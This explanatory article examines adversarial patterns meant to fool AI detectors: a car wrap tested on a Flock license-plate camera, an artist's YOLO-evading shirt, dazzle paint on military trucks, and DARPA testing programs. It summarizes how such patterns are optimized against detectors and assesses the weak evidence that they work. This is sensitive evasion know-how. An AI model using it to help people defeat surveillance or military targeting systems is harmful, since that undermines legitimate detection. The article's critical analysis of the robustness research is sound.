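The car wrap that Bill Swearingen tested in the United States is an optimized pattern. Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that makes patterns meant to stop surveillance software from recognizing people and cars. His program draws a pattern, runs detectors on an image of an object covered with it, and adjusts the pattern if they still find the object. He ran 31.7 million such tests, all digital, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Most of the designs are repeating tiles, so that part of the pattern remains after the fabric is cut and is visible from any side.

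Swearingen says the program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tested. This doesn't show that the patterns work on commercial products, which may use a modified detector or add other checks. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless concluded that they can fool Flock license plate cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running the face-recognition software Clearview AI. Swearingen told Fast Company that beating any single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once.

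The most informative test used a camera from Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and read their license plates. Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past the camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch in August, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

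The video, released later, was less favorable. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera does not save a picture when confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to reduce it to below that level. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had wrapped the windows too.

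This fits the earlier evidence that bare windows and wheels help a detector find a camouflaged car. It is also a rare test on a commercial product that the pattern's designer did not control. But it does not provide a miss rate. Carscoops does not report the number of passes or the camera's confidence in the wrapped car, and it does not mention a test with a plain wrap over the body and windows. A car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever its color, so the computed pattern may have contributed little to the result.

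A single miss is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the camera fails anyway. Jalopnik notes that the city of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate is different from missing a car, and the camera did detect the plain Yaris, but several passes with each finish would have made the comparison much more reliable.

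Roadside cameras are fixed and see every passing car from much the same angles. This helps the attacker, because a pattern on a car has to work from fewer angles than one on a stop sign. But a driver passes many cameras. If a wrap had an independent 90% chance of hiding the car from each camera, the car would get past ten cameras unrecorded on only about 35% of trips. The wrap would also cover the windows and make the car easy for people to recognize.

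### A shirt held up to a camera

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after police installed object-recognition cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a busy subway stop. He ran YOLO on his own camera and changed the pattern step by step to lower the model's confidence in detecting a person. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt for the news site 404 Media. On the screen, YOLO drew a box labeled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

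A reporter saw the effect on live video, so it was not limited to a single lucky frame. But he held the shirt instead of wearing it, which avoids the folds and side views that weaken printed clothing, and he reports no distances, angles or miss rate. He also describes no comparison with an ordinary shirt, which would have covered part of his body too. Weckert does not know what software the police cameras use, and said he could not claim that the shirt works on them.

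Shoppers can already buy similar clothes, but the evidence that they work is similarly informal. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked in front of an off-the-shelf security camera in garments from two brands, and the camera did not detect the reviewer in any of them. A pair of reflective glasses defeated the face recognition on the reviewer's phone but did not prevent the camera's "human detected" alert, as might be expected of glasses that cover only the eyes.

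The computer security writer Bruce Schneier worries that people will rely on such products. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he calls clothing designed to fool face recognition a cool idea but probably "mostly security theater", because there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. His argument applies equally to clothing designed to fool person detectors.

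### How long a pattern lasts

Experts expect the truck paint to stop working once Ukraine's developers have enough pictures of it. Humphreys said any particular paint job would work only briefly, according to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his research group, the Radionavigation Laboratory. The developers would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24 that Ukraine could update its algorithms after encountering enough of the trucks.

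None of them gave a number of weeks or months. The time depends mainly on how quickly pictures accumulate, and drones that film supply routes every day should produce them fast. Developers might not have to wait, since they could digitally paint stripes on the trucks in their existing pictures, though training on these may not work as well as training on real ones.

Marijan warned that retraining a model too aggressively on one pattern might make it flag things that merely resemble that pattern, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. With an armed drone, such an error could kill people. Russia can also change the paint, and the swirls that appeared soon after the stripes may be an example. The Brave1 spokesperson said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers adapt in response.

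Swearingen tries to delay retraining by keeping his strongest patterns off the internet, so that camera operators cannot train detectors on them. Each garment in his first limited run has a pattern generated for one buyer, which gives operators fewer copies to learn from. These measures may not help for long, because detectors retrained against computed patches have also resisted patches that were not used in the retraining. Unique patterns make independent testing harder, since a buyer cannot assume that one shirt's result applies to another.

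Weckert treats the problem as part of the design and plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, much as fashion brands release summer and winter collections. Koebler notes that many older anti-surveillance designs no longer work because the software has improved. Someone wearing such a shirt usually couldn't tell when a camera's software had changed. An army can at least look for a change in its losses, though many other things affect those too.

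### Military programs for testing attacks

Most of this uncertainty comes from a lack of controlled tests. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up two programs to provide them. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), paid for shared tools so that researchers could compare attacks and defenses under the same conditions. One tool, Armory, runs a chosen attack against a chosen defense and records the result. Its tasks include finding and tracking objects in simulated street scenes. Another, Apricot, is the collection of about a thousand photographs of printed patches in real places that Zheng and colleagues later used to retrain patch filters. Because the photographs are separate, researchers can use them to measure an attack's success on each image but not over a camera's whole approach to the target.

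A later program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is closer to the situation in Ukraine. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, for military ground vehicles and aircraft that use AI. The team would combine physical patterns with electronic warfare and cyberattacks and test complete systems in realistic operations.

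Even specialists find it difficult to move an attack from simulation to a real person. A researcher at Two Six Technologies, which developed Armory, describes optimizing two patterns in simulation, then wearing one made of duct tape and another made of cardboard squares. Both failed. The squares would not stay in place or keep facing the camera, and the simulation had not modeled how materials wrap around a body, bend and cast shadows on it.
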